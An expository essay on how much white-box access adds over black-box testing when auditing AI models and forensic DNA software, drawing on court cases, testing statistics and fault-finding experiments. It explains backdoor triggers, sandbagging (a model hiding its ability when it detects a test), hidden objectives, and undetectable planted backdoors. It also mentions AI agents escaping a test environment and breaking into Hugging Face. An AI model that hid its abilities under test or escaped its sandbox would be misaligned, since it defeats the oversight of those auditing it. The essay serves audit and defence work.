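# What White-Box Access Finds That Black-Box Testing of AI Systems Misses

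## Access, defects and the systems under audit

An audit of a computer system is a structured check of whether the system does what it is supposed to do. Developers audit their own products. Outside auditors include regulators, academic researchers, hired firms and, in criminal trials, defence experts who examine the software behind a piece of evidence. What an auditor can examine depends on the access the system's owner grants. An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs, while one with white-box access can also read, run and alter the system's internals. The terms come from software testing and computer security, and are now used in a debate about artificial intelligence, in which auditors ask for more access and companies, citing trade secrets and privacy, prefer to give less.

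Evidence on what white-box access adds comes from court cases and experiments. In cases about DNA and breath-alcohol tests, some makers of forensic software have had to show their source code to opposing experts. In the experiments, researchers have deliberately put defects into AI models, given auditors different degrees of access, and counted who found them.

### Degrees of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They distinguish four main kinds of access by what the auditor receives.

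An auditor with black-box access can run test sets, which are inputs with known correct outputs. The auditor can also look for inputs that might make the system fail, either by writing them by hand or by using a program to search for them. A third method is to build an attack on another model whose internals are open, then try it on the system under audit.

Grey-box access adds limited internal information of various kinds, commonly the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next word. Small changes in those probabilities can guide a search for an input that makes the model fail, even when the output text stays the same.

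White-box access gives an auditor a neural network's weights (the learned numbers that determine what it computes), activations (the values it computes between input and output) and gradients (how much the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly). Gradients let an attacker calculate how to change an input instead of guessing. The auditor can also alter the activations directly, try to work out what parts of the network do, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further so that its weights change. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor can run all these procedures through an interface but cannot copy the weights.

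Outside-the-box access lets an auditor see records about the system, such as training data, specifications, documentation, test logs and lists of known faults. The auditor can use them to examine how the developers worked, test what earlier tests did not cover, and trace a problem to the decision or data that caused it.

Writers disagree about whether access to source code counts as white-box access. Casper and colleagues class it as outside-the-box access, as does *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which also moves custom fine-tuning into that category. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code as white-box. Much of the disagreement can be resolved by considering the code's role in each kind of system. The code behind a neural network is largely a record of how developers produced the weights. In a conventional program, such as the forensic ones, the code is the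 system itself, so reading it is white-box access.

An AI system accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so an auditor limited to queries has to guess which ones matter. The auditor also may not be able to tell whether a harmless reply came from the model or from a filter placed after it. And a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, show that none does. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. Testers can collect conversations and look for pandering. With access to the model's internals, they could also train a probe, a simple classifier, on its internal activity. If the probe could not tell whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to the user's politics.

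The paper acknowledges that some black-box attacks compete well with white-box ones, particularly against language models, and that the tools for interpreting a network's insides are imperfect. It treats deep access as necessary for a rigorous audit but not sufficient. The paper surveys techniques and contains no experiment in which auditors with different access search the same system. It therefore establishes that white-box auditors have more things they can try, but not that they find more defects.

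*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Queries give concrete evidence about the particular system under audit, work regardless of what is inside it, and produce outputs that reflect how it would behave in use. This is compatible with the position of Casper and colleagues, because black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient.

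Later schemes have more steps. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) grades access in cumulative levels, and its more demanding provisions include a detailed breakdown of the training data and the thresholds of safety filters. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, treat access as a scale. At level 0 the auditor sees only the output, at level 1 the raw score or the word probabilities, and at level 2 the network's last hidden layer. Higher levels expose earlier layers, moving back towards the input. They also vary the number of queries the auditor may make and the computing capacity of the auditing method, because a company unwilling to open its model might still allow more of either.

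Actual access falls short of all these schemes. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outside evaluators rarely if ever receive training data or model internals. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation that followed. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, so they had less than black-box access to it.

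### Code and weights

People write source code to carry out a method that they can state. For instance, the maker of a forensic program may publish a statistical model as a set of equations, which programmers then turn into code. *Validation of probabilistic genotyping software for use in forensic DNA casework* (2015) separates the model from its implementation in software. A reviewer who has both can check line by line whether the code implements the equations correctly.

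Code can implement a poor formula perfectly, so agreement between the two does not settle whether the method suits the job. The UK Forensic Science Regulator's *Software validation for DNA mixture interpretation* sets a wider test for validation, which requires objective evidence that a method is fit for the specific purpose intended.

Weights, by contrast, come from training. Developers start with a network whose weights are roughly random, feed it examples, measure the error in its outputs, adjust every weight to reduce that error, and repeat this many thousands of times. The trained network can be quite small. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained networks to screen requests for radiotherapy plans, and their main networks have 433 numbers each. Each network takes eight facts about a request and passes them through two layers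 of 16 units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum on only if it is positive. If the final score is positive, the request goes to a physicist.

The network's 433 weights describe its behaviour completely, in the sense that anyone who has them could work out its decision on any request by hand. But nobody chose their values. The clinical protocol that the network should follow has four rules, which determine which requests need a physicist but not what any individual weight should be. An auditor can therefore check the network's decisions against the protocol, but has no specification for checking each weight.

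The problem is worse for large language models, because no short protocol covers everything they should do. In a 2025 essay on interpretability, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that an ordinary program does something because a person programmed it to, whereas the developers of a generative model cannot explain in precise terms why it chose the words it did when summarising a document. He repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that people grow such systems more than they build them.

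A recent exception is *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model wrote the weights of small networks directly from a plain-language specification, without any training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved 12 of 15 such networks exact on every input in a stated range. One of the 12, which was meant to give the day of the week for a date, needed a correction first. The language model had written one constant as 4 instead of 5, so every answer was a day out. This is a familiar kind of programming bug, in a weight that has a correct value. These networks compute rules that someone could write down, such as a checksum for card numbers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that an ordinary program is simpler for a stand-alone rule, and developers mostly train networks for tasks where nobody has such a rule.

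### DNA mixtures and the likelihood ratio

Much of the forensic software in dispute interprets DNA mixtures. To make a DNA profile, a laboratory examines around two dozen places on the genome where a short sequence repeats a number of times that varies from person to person. Analysts call each variant an allele and name it by its number of repeats. Everyone has two alleles at each place, one from each parent, and the two may be the same. When several people have left DNA on one surface, the instrument shows all their alleles together, without marking whose is whose. Small samples are harder to interpret because an allele may fail to show up (drop-out), and false peaks from the copying process can pass for traces of another contributor.

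Analysts express the strength of such evidence as a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if a named person contributed to it than if an unknown person did. In symbols,

LR = Pr(E | H₁) / Pr(E | H₂),

where E is the evidence, H₁ the proposition that the named person contributed, and H₂ the proposition that someone unknown did instead.

A training page of the US National Institute of Justice gives an example with two contributors, one of them the victim. At one of the five places examined, the sample shows alleles 19 and 23. The victim has two copies of 19, and the suspect has 19 and 23. If the sample came from the victim and the suspect, this result is certain, so the numerator of the likelihood ratio is 1. If it came from the victim and a stranger, the stranger must have supplied the 23, and so has either two copies of 23 or one 19 and one 23. In the population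 used, allele 19 has a frequency of 0.0561 and allele 23 a frequency of 0.1581. The chance that a stranger fits, which is the denominator, is therefore 0.1581² + 2 × 0.0561 × 0.1581, or about 0.043. The second term is doubled because either parent could have passed on either allele. The ratio at this place is 1 divided by 0.043, or roughly 23. Multiplying the ratios from all five places gives about 900,000.

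That figure means that the evidence is about 900,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if a stranger did. It does not mean that the suspect is 900,000 times more likely than a stranger to be the contributor. *Likelihood Ratios for Mixtures*, a set of training slides from NIST, the US measurement institute, tests students on this confusion. The mistake is like concluding that an animal with four legs is almost certainly a cow because a cow almost certainly has four legs.

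The hand calculation assumes that no allele has dropped out and that the contributors are unrelated. For harder samples, laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software, such as STRmix and TrueAllele, which weighs the many combinations of contributors' alleles that could have produced the peaks. Its output depends on choices people make. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review for the same institute, reproduces an example in which one set of data from two places on the genome gave four different ratios. The ratio was 4,143 when the victim was assumed to be a contributor and 2,895 without that assumption. A correction for shared ancestry in the population lowered it to 1,144. When the alternative contributor was the suspect's untested brother instead of a stranger, it fell to 8. On the verbal scale that the US Department of Justice adopted in 2018, 4,143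 is "moderate support" and 8 is "limited support".

Butler and colleagues conclude that for any given sample there is "no single, true likelihood ratio". An auditor of a program that computes these ratios may therefore lack what software engineers call a test oracle, an independent way to know the correct output for a test input. The program can still be wrong if it fails to compute the ratio that its method and assumptions imply.

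### Kinds of defect

A defect is a property of a system that makes it depart from what it is supposed to do, whether or not a test has found it. Seven kinds of defect matter for comparing forms of access.

| Kind of defect | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Code that departs from the published method | The published formula averages five readings; the code averages only the last four. |
| A fault under rare conditions | A ticket machine charges the right fare except on journeys that run past midnight on 31 December. |
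| A wrong but plausible number | A DNA program outputs a ratio of 40,000 for a sample where its own method gives 4,000. |
| A right answer for a wrong reason | A network recognises diseased leaves because the photographer laid every diseased leaf on a grey cloth. |
| A hidden objective | A shopping assistant steers customers to one manufacturer's goods and denies it when a customer asks. |
| Ability or conduct that changes under test | A model fails chemistry questions set out like an exam and answers the same questions for an ordinary user. |
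| Poor development practice | A team releases a new version without rerunning its tests and keeps no list of known faults. |

The rare condition that sets off unusual behaviour is called a trigger. The grey cloth is a confound, a pattern in the training data that lets a model give right answers for a wrong reason. Performing below one's real ability on a test is called sandbagging.

The kinds of defect overlap. For example, code that drops one of five readings departs from the published method, and the user may see only a plausible wrong number. Poor development practice fits the definition least well, since a careless team can still produce a sound program. It is in the table because untested changes can easily introduce the other defects.

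Nobody has a full list of a real system's defects, so nobody can tell how many an audit missed. Researchers therefore plant defects in a system so that they can score the audit against a known list. Nusrat and Nusrat planted theirs through the training data. In one set of networks, every training request that broke the dose limit for the jaw also broke a separate cap on the maximum dose. A network could learn to copy one verdict from the other and pass any test drawn from the same cases. In another set, they shifted the threshold for the spinal cord by 3 gray, the unit of radiation dose. A third set had a trigger based on the volume to be treated. The protocol sends requests that name a missing structure to a physicist, but these requests went through to automated planning if the volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

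They also trained healthy networks with no planted flaw. Three of these made 3, 1 and 0 errors on 416,809 test requests, so "healthy" means very nearly correct. An experiment needs healthy networks because an auditor who reported a defect in every network would never miss a flawed one. Reporting a defect in a healthy network is a false alarm, which counts against the auditor just as a missed defect does.

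## What input-output testing can establish and where it stops

Black-box testing shows how a system behaves in use, regardless of how it works inside. A tester who can tell right outputs from wrong ones can calculate an error rate, which a court or hospital can compare with the error rate of whatever the system would replace.

Evidence from input-output testing can carry a lot of weight in court. Police in Pennsylvania found a gun in a bag that also held Hunter Anderson's identity card. TrueAllele, a DNA-analysis program, gave a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion in favour of his having left DNA on the gun. Anderson asked to see the program's source code. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (Bove, 2026), a federal appeals court held that the DNA evidence was admissible without the source code because the defence could test the program from outside.

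In the test he had in mind, a laboratory mixes DNA from known people and runs the mixture through the program. A ratio that supports the presence of someone who is not in the mixture is a false positive, and a ratio that counts against someone who is in it is a false negative. In a 2014 study that TrueAllele's developer conducted with Virginia's forensic science department, the false-positive rate was 0.005%. The developer put the rate for analysts comparing profiles by hand at 2% to 6%. The prosecution listed 42 validation studies of the program. Eight were peer-reviewed, and the developer had helped to write seven of those. The defence could also use a computer running TrueAllele to test the program on about 27,000 DNA profiles from a university laboratory.

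Bove was deciding only whether a jury could hear the evidence, and he noted that the legal standard at that stage does not require the evidence to be correct.

### Three ways to test

In random testing, the tester samples inputs from those the system will receive in use and counts the failures. This gives an error rate for ordinary use, provided the tester knows the right answer for each input.

If someone has written down a rule for what the system should do, testers can use it to work out the right answers for as many inputs as they like. Nusrat and Nusrat turned their four-rule radiotherapy protocol into a short program and compared its decisions with each network's on 399,528 requests. The healthy networks made almost no errors. Networks with a confound or a shifted threshold made between 10,523 and 76,876 errors, and those with a planted trigger made between 354 and 473. Running all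 21 networks took 0.4 seconds.

Software engineers call this kind of check verification, to distinguish it from validation, which tests more broadly whether a product is fit for its purpose. Verification works only if the written requirement is precise enough for the product to fail it. The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender's *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2025), a defence brief from a hearing about STRmix, gives the example of a bridge. An engineer can test whether the bridge will hold a two-axle truck weighing 20,000 pounds, but not whether it will "hold the weight of traffic". According to the brief, STRmix's developers built the program without a requirements document and wrote one only after a defence expert criticised them for not having one.

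A third method is to run the same input through a second program, written by other people, and compare the outputs. In Anderson's case, TrueAllele's maker ran the DNA profiles through five unaffiliated programs, and each gave a ratio similar to TrueAllele's. Unlike the validation studies, this method tests the actual input on which the case depended. However, programs that share a mistaken assumption will agree on a wrong answer, and when two programs disagree, the comparison does not show which one is wrong.

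### The arithmetic of random testing

Suppose a fault affects a fraction p of the inputs that a system meets in use. A single random test misses it with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, n of them all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one test hits the fault is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fault occurs once in 100,000 inputs on average, a thousand tests have about a 1% chance of finding it. Even 100,000 tests, in which the fault should occur once on average, will miss it more than a third of the time. A 95% chance of finding it requires 299,572 tests.

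The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures. If the chance of a clean run, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 5%, then n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. By this result, which statisticians call the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 95% means that if the true rate were higher than that, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty.

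| Random tests | Chance of hitting a fault that affects 1 input in 100,000 | Failure rate that a clean run rules out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | above 1 in 333 |
| 10,000 | 10% | above 1 in 3,333 |
| 100,000 | 63% | above 1 in 33,333 |
| 300,000 | 95% | above 1 in 100,000 |

Whether this is good enough depends on how much use the system gets. If it handles a million cases a year, the fault would cause about ten failures. Ten thousand tests without a failure would be compatible with as many as 300 failures a year.

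How much testing can establish also depends on how much time and work each test takes. The networks with a planted trigger failed on roughly 1 request in 1,000, so about 3,000 random requests would have a 95% chance of exposing one, and a computer can run those in a moment. A DNA laboratory that has to prepare each mixture by hand cannot easily run 300,000 tests.

Some error rates are far too small to have been measured by counting errors. The developer of TrueAllele estimated the chance of a false positive in Anderson's case at about one in 146 trillion. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 440 trillion tests without a false positive to support that figure directly. As Bove reports, the developer based the estimate on the strength of the likelihood ratio. The estimate therefore assumes that the program computed the ratio correctly, and cannot be evidence that it did.

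The formula assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the tester can recognise a wrong output. Either assumption can fail. Even when both hold, the formula gives only a rate, which does not identify the inputs that produce wrong outputs.

### Right answers on either side of a wrong one

Engineers who test physical structures can usually reason from one test to another. *Declaration of Dr. Mats Heimdahl and Dr. Jeanna Matthews* (2020), by two computer scientists whom the defence had hired in another TrueAllele case, gives the example of a crane that lifts boats at a marina. Once the crane has lifted a boat of a certain weight, everyone can be confident that it will lift one weighing 40% as much, whatever the boat's colour, the owner's name or the day of the week. But the software that handles the marina's paperwork may fail on red boats, long names or weekend transactions if its programmers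 did not provide for them, even if it works perfectly on everything else. Heimdahl and Matthews concluded that test results for software "cannot be interpolated".

In their example, a program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n and stores the total in a format that can hold nothing above 4,294,967,295. When n is 92,672, the total is 4,294,096,128, which fits. When n is 92,689, the total is 4,295,671,705, which does not. In many programming languages, the stored number then starts again from zero, like the mileage counter in an old car, and the program would output 704,409. The last correct answer comes at n = 92,681, so a tester could try every number up to that point and see more than 92,000 correct answers in a row without any warning that the next would be wrong.

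Neural networks can behave similarly, even though their internal scores change continuously with the input. A network with the trigger described earlier can send a request to a physicist when the volume to be treated is 210 or 218 cubic centimetres, but to automated planning when it is 214.

A long run of good results on representative samples rules out frequent, gross faults, so Heimdahl and Matthews go too far when they say that validation studies reveal "exceedingly little" about how well programmers have implemented a method. The rule of three does not assume that neighbouring inputs behave alike, so it holds for discontinuous software too. Their argument is stronger when the question is about one particular result. A defendant wants to know whether the program was right about one sample, and it could have been wrong about that sample even if its average error rate is low.

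A better black-box test would aim at the places where programs tend to break. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 binary digits, which sets the limit of 4,294,967,295, so an experienced tester would try totals just below and just above it. They would also try empty fields, very long names, negative numbers and the last day of the year. This finds many faults that random inputs would miss, but the tester has to guess where the boundaries are, while someone with the source code can look them up. For a single disputed result, the tester can run that exact input through other programs, or change it slightly and see whether the output jumps. Heimdahl and Matthews went further and asked that defence experts be able to step through the code line by line on the inputs from the defendant's own case.

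### Plausible outputs and no answer key

Anyone with a calculator can see that 704,409 is the wrong sum, but other outputs are much harder to check. In the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the judges compared DNA software with a breath-alcohol machine. A laboratory can check the machine against a blood sample because the driver's blood contains a definite amount of alcohol, but there is no true value to check the software's likelihood ratio against. The judges decided that the closest substitute was to examine how the code worked, and ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code under a protective order, the opposite of what Bove decided five years later.

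Mixtures of known DNA solve only part of this problem. The tester knows who contributed, and therefore which side of 1 the ratio should normally fall on. But the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender points out that ratios of 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 would all count as correct for a true contributor. A program that reported 40,000 where its own method gives 4,000 would pass every such test. TrueAllele's false-positive rate of 0.005% is good evidence that the program rarely implicates people who are absent from a mixture. It is much weaker evidence that the size of each ratio is right, and the size matters to a jury.

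Comparing programs is of limited use here because DNA programs can disagree without either having a coding error. The same brief cites a study in which STRmix and TrueAllele both favored the conclusion that a person had not contributed to a sample, but their ratios differed by a factor of at least 100,000. It cites another in which different programs favored opposite conclusions. A tester therefore cannot assume that any one program's result is correct. The agreement of five programs in Anderson's case is some evidence against a coding error, since independently written programs are unlikely to contain the same mistake, but a "similar" ratio does not rule out a modest error.

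The tester can improve on this by starting with samples simple enough to calculate by hand, such as the two-person mixture described earlier, where the ratio at one place on the genome is about 23. For harder samples, a second team can write its own program from the same published equations. If both programs use the same data and assumptions, a difference between their results suggests a mistake in one of them. The comparison has to allow for small differences, because STRmix explores possible explanations by random sampling and never gives exactly the same result twice.

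A tester can also check how outputs relate to one another, which software engineers call metamorphic testing. For example, listing the same data in a different order should not change the ratio. A more demanding check, based on the definition of the likelihood ratio, compares one mixture with many random people who did not contribute to it. The denominator of each ratio, which assumes an unknown contributor, is the average of the numerator over everyone in the population. The ratios of random people should therefore average about 1, leaving aside corrections for shared ancestry. If a program made every ratio ten times too large, the average would be about 10, and the tester would notice the error without knowing the correct ratio for anyone.

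This check has two weaknesses. The average may depend on very few people who fit the mixture by chance and have enormous ratios, so a small sample can miss them and give an average close to zero. An error that raises some ratios and lowers others may also leave the average unchanged.

### Test data with the same confound as the training data

A neural network can score well on a test without having learned the intended task, and a larger test set does not fix this. Nusrat and Nusrat recall that instead of learning to recognise disease, some networks for reading chest X-rays learned to recognise a metal marker that staff had placed on the patient. Developers commonly set aside part of their data for testing before they train a network. If the marker accompanies the disease throughout the data, it also does so in the test images, and a network that looks only for the marker will score very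 well.

The fault has a frequency of zero among the test inputs, whatever its frequency in the clinic. The chance of hitting it is therefore 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ, which is zero however many images from the same source are tested. The 3/n bound still holds, but only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs.

The remedy is to find or make inputs that separate the two, such as images of patients who have the disease but no marker, and of healthy patients with a marker. Images from another hospital may happen to include such cases. The tester can also edit the metal marker out of an image and see whether the model's diagnosis changes. This does not require knowing the correct diagnosis, since removing the marker should not affect it. Both methods work best when the tester already suspects that the model relies on a particular feature, and records of how the developers collected the training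 data are a good place to look for such features.

Testing is easier when a written rule specifies the correct output for every input. Nusrat and Nusrat's training data never contained a request that broke only the jaw rule, but their protocol still specified the right decision for such a request. They could therefore draw test requests from the whole range of possible inputs, and the confounds showed up as tens of thousands of errors. Nobody has a rule that gives the correct diagnosis for every chest X-ray a tester might invent.

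### Systems that behave differently under test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could recognise an official emissions test. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and cut them back on the road. Every laboratory result was accurate for test conditions but did not show what the cars emitted on the road. Repeating the test could not have revealed the problem, just as more images with markers could not, because the fault never occurred under test conditions.

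To behave differently when tested, a system only needs a cue that distinguishes a test from ordinary use. In a car, the cue might be that the wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still. A language model that sandbags could hide an ability when it detects a cue such as the layout of an exam question.

Testers can get around this by removing the cues. Researchers at West Virginia University used black-box testing to help expose Volkswagen, measuring exhaust from cars on the open road. Similarly, an auditor can test a language model with requests copied from real users, or ask the same question once as an exam item and once as a casual request and compare the answers. A difference between the answers is more informative than agreement, because the auditor does not know which cue the system responds to and may have left it in both versions.

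### Triggers that efficient testing cannot find

The hardest case is a deliberately hidden trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a network to decide on loans. The company plants a trigger, a tiny change to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that turns a refusal into an approval. It then sells this knowledge to applicants. The bank tests the network on a sample of past applications and finds it accurate, because almost no ordinary application contains the trigger.

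Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method of querying a model can detect certain planted triggers, and no efficient method at all can detect certain others, even with access to the network's weights. A method is efficient if its computing time does not grow out of all proportion to the size of the problem. The result about querying applies to any model. The proofs about weights cover particular ways of training fairly simple networks, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open how far they extend to other popular methods. White-box access therefore does not guarantee that an auditor will find a trigger, although the proofs do not show that the triggers attackers plant in practice are undetectable.

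Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, identified a class of triggers that lack part of this protection. Attackers often plant a trigger by adding falsely labelled examples to the training data. In the setting Kaneko analyses, the training procedure learns the rule for what counts as a trigger from those examples. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the same rule by repeating the procedure. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no trigger that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

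The result is about working out a trigger's rule from examples of the trigger, which is a different task from discovering that a model has one. An auditor who has never seen the trigger fire has no examples to start from.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that do not depend on detection. The bank could require proof that the company trained the network honestly, including how it chose random numbers, since their attacks on simple networks tamper with those numbers. The bank could also add random noise to each application before feeding it to the network, which may disrupt a trigger that relies on a very small change. However, the bank needs to know roughly how large that change is, and a company that knows what noise to expect can design a trigger to survive it.

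## How source code is reviewed

A reviewer with the source code can look up the boundaries that a black-box tester has to guess. But reading code is slow, and some faults are much easier to see when the program runs. A thorough review therefore involves both reading the code and running it, and it requires more than the code itself.

### The steps of a review

The reviewer starts by collecting the complete source code, the specification and the fault records. In *State v. Pickett*, the New Jersey case about TrueAllele, the defence also asked for the third-party code libraries that the program uses, because faults in those can make the program go wrong too. Without a specification, the reviewer can see what the program does but not whether it should do it. Fault records show where the program has failed before and what the developers changed in response, which helps the reviewer find weak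 spots and notice when a repair has caused a new fault.

Next, the reviewer builds the source code into a working program and confirms that it is the version that produced the disputed result. One check is to run the original data through the rebuilt program and see whether the same result comes out. If the program uses random sampling, the reviewer also needs the same starting value for the random numbers. A reviewer who doesn't confirm the version may be studying the wrong program. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division, the technology and justice organisation Upturn pointed out that the version of TrueAllele in Pickett's case was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited. None of those studies would have detected a fault that programmers introduced later.

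The reviewer then compares the code with the published method. One technique is to work out what each small piece of code does, combine the pieces until they describe the whole program, and check that description against the specification. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) uses a small program for handling lists of numbers. One of its routines was supposed to return the first number in a list, or zero if the list was empty. The code returned zero whenever the length of the list was less than or equal to 1, instead of less than 1, so it also returned zero for any list that held a single number. A reviewer can find this error by comparing one line of code with one sentence of the specification, but a tester has to try a list with exactly one number.

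Another of their programs kept records of publications under three-letter keys and used the key ZZZ internally to mark the end of the input, so it ignored any real publication with that key. A tester picking at random from the 17,576 possible keys would need about 53,000 tries for a 95% chance of hitting ZZZ, though an experienced tester might try it early because it is the last key in alphabetical order. A review that leaves out the comparison with the published method may still find crashes and careless programming, but it cannot show that the program does what its makers describe in court. Such a comparison exposed an undocumented calculation in FST, New York City's own DNA program.

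An automatic analyser can search the code for patterns that often accompany faults, such as a database connection that the program may never close. It applies the same rules to every line, whereas people get tired and overlook things. But those rules don't describe what the program is meant to do, so the analyser will pass a neatly written line that computes the wrong formula. Its warnings also need checking. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, ran two analysers on OpenMRS, a medical records system with nearly 4 million lines of code, and judged only 20 of the 962 warnings to be mistaken. They contrast this with *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* by Austin and colleagues (2013), which found that between 74% and 98% of the warnings were mistaken in three smaller medical systems.

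The reviewer then runs the program on data from a real case, pausing it to look at the values it has computed. With a DNA program, this can show the ratio at each place on the genome before the program multiplies the ratios together. The reviewer can check the simpler ones by hand and see whether the program has left any out. Without this step, it can be hard to tell from the code and the final ratio which of the program's many branches a sample went through.

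If a routine looks wrong, the reviewer corrects it, reruns a set of test data and compares the new results with the old. The comparison shows how large the fault's effect is and which samples it affects. A fault may be as minor as the misspelt error message in one of Basili and Selby's programs, or it may change a likelihood ratio by a factor of ten. Without this comparison, a court may hear that a program contains errors but not learn whether any of them affected the evidence.

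### Reading compared with testing

Basili and Selby measured how well people find faults by reading code and by testing. They ran the experiment three times between 1982 and 1984, twice with students at the University of Maryland and once with professional programmers at NASA and the Computer Sciences Corporation. The 74 participants worked on four programs of 145 to 365 lines, which together contained 34 faults. Most of the faults were mistakes the original programmers had made, and the researchers added others that were typical of such software. Each participant examined three programs, using a different method on each.

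Code readers had the specification and the source code but could not run the program. Black-box testers also had the specification, and they could run the program without seeing its code. In statement-coverage testing, the remaining method, participants read the code and designed tests to run every statement at least once. They received the specification only after running the tests, and used it to judge the outputs.

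| Participants | Code reading | Black-box testing | Statement-coverage testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students, 1982 | 4.10 | 4.45 | 3.28 |
| 13 students, 1983 | 3.00 | 3.77 | 3.08 |
| 32 professionals, 1984 | 5.09 | 4.47 | 3.25 |

The figures are the average number of faults one person found in one program. The professionals found the most faults by reading, although most of them were used to black-box testing and believed it was the most effective method. They also found faults faster by reading, at 3.3 an hour against 1.8 for either kind of testing. Among the students, reading had no advantage over black-box testing. The professionals had ten years' experience on average and the students less than two, which may explain the difference, but the groups also worked on somewhat different programs and used different programming languages.

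Readers found nearly half of the interface faults, in which one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another. Black-box testers found about 31% of them, and statement-coverage testers about a quarter. Black-box testers found about two thirds of the control faults, which send the program down the wrong branch, while the other two groups each found less than half.

Although the statement-coverage testers had seen the code, they found fewer faults than the black-box testers in two of the three groups. Their tests ran 97% of the statements on average, but the share of statements a test set ran had no relation to the number of faults it found. One reason is that a test designed to run every existing statement is poorly suited to finding a missing one. In 44% of attempts, these testers found none of the faults that consisted of something left out. Access to code is therefore of limited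 use to an auditor who does not compare the code with what the program is supposed to do.

Whatever the method, one person found on average only about half of a program's faults. In the two kinds of testing, Basili and Selby found that the testers' inputs made 68% of the faults visible in the output, but the testers noticed only 70% of those. When the professionals estimated what share of the faults they had found, the code readers' estimates correlated strongly with the actual share (0.79), while the black-box testers' estimates had no relation to it. An auditor needs a reliable estimate when telling a court how many faults may remain undiscovered.

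Other early experiments had different results. Basili and Selby cite one by Hetzel in which reading did worse than testing, and one by Myers in which the methods found equally many faults but group reviews of code took more labor. Both experiments used different ways of reading from Basili and Selby's. All these results come from a time when programs were much smaller. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines, more than 450 times as many as the longest program in Basili and Selby's experiment.

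### How far the findings overlap

More recent comparisons concern security vulnerabilities, the faults that attackers can exploit. Finifter and Wagner (2011), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, used nine versions of the same website, which nine professional teams had each written in 30 hours. Finifter read the code of all nine, and confirmed each suspected vulnerability by working out how to exploit it. The researchers also attacked the running sites with an automated black-box tool. Together the two methods found 91 vulnerabilities:

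- reading alone found 52;
- the black-box tool alone found 20;
- both found the remaining 19.

Even this overlap is misleading, because 18 of the 19 shared findings were in a single website that had almost no protection against one common attack. In the other eight websites, the two methods shared only one of 58 findings.

Reading the source code was better than the tool at finding ways around the login and permission checks. It also found every instance of insecure password storage, while the tool found none. A login page works the same for the user whether the site stores passwords safely or as plain text, so the fault appears in the code but not in ordinary outputs. The tool was better at finding places where an attacker could slip commands into the site's database.

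The 20 vulnerabilities that Finifter missed show how a code review can fail. Eight were in ready-made code from other suppliers, which he had not examined. Another eight resembled vulnerabilities he had found elsewhere in the same website, so he evidently knew what to look for but overlooked them. The remaining four were unlike anything he had found in that site, and he may have lacked the knowledge to spot them.

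In this experiment, a person had the code and a machine did not, so the result reflects more than the difference in access. Elder and colleagues offer a closer comparison because they used automated tools both with and without the code. Two analysers that read the source code of OpenMRS found 823 vulnerabilities, while two automated tools without the code found 23. People also searched the running system by hand, some following a written plan and others exploring freely. Together, these black-box methods found 211 vulnerabilities, only one of which was among the 823. The two source-code analysers had only ten findings in common.

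These totals overstate the advantage of having the code. Elder and colleagues classed only 142 of the analysers' 823 findings as more severe, compared with 165 of the 185 that people found by exploring freely. An auditor who wanted the most serious problems would have done slightly better without the source code, at least on this system. No one in the study read the code by hand, since it was far too long. Austin and colleagues also found that the methods turned up largely different vulnerabilities. Analysers found the most coding mistakes, and people following a written test plan found the most design flaws.

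The exact proportions will not carry over to forensic software, because security flaws are different from errors in a likelihood ratio. But the small overlap is a good reason to use both approaches, and it means that a clean result from one method is weak evidence of what the other would find.

### Independent verification and validation

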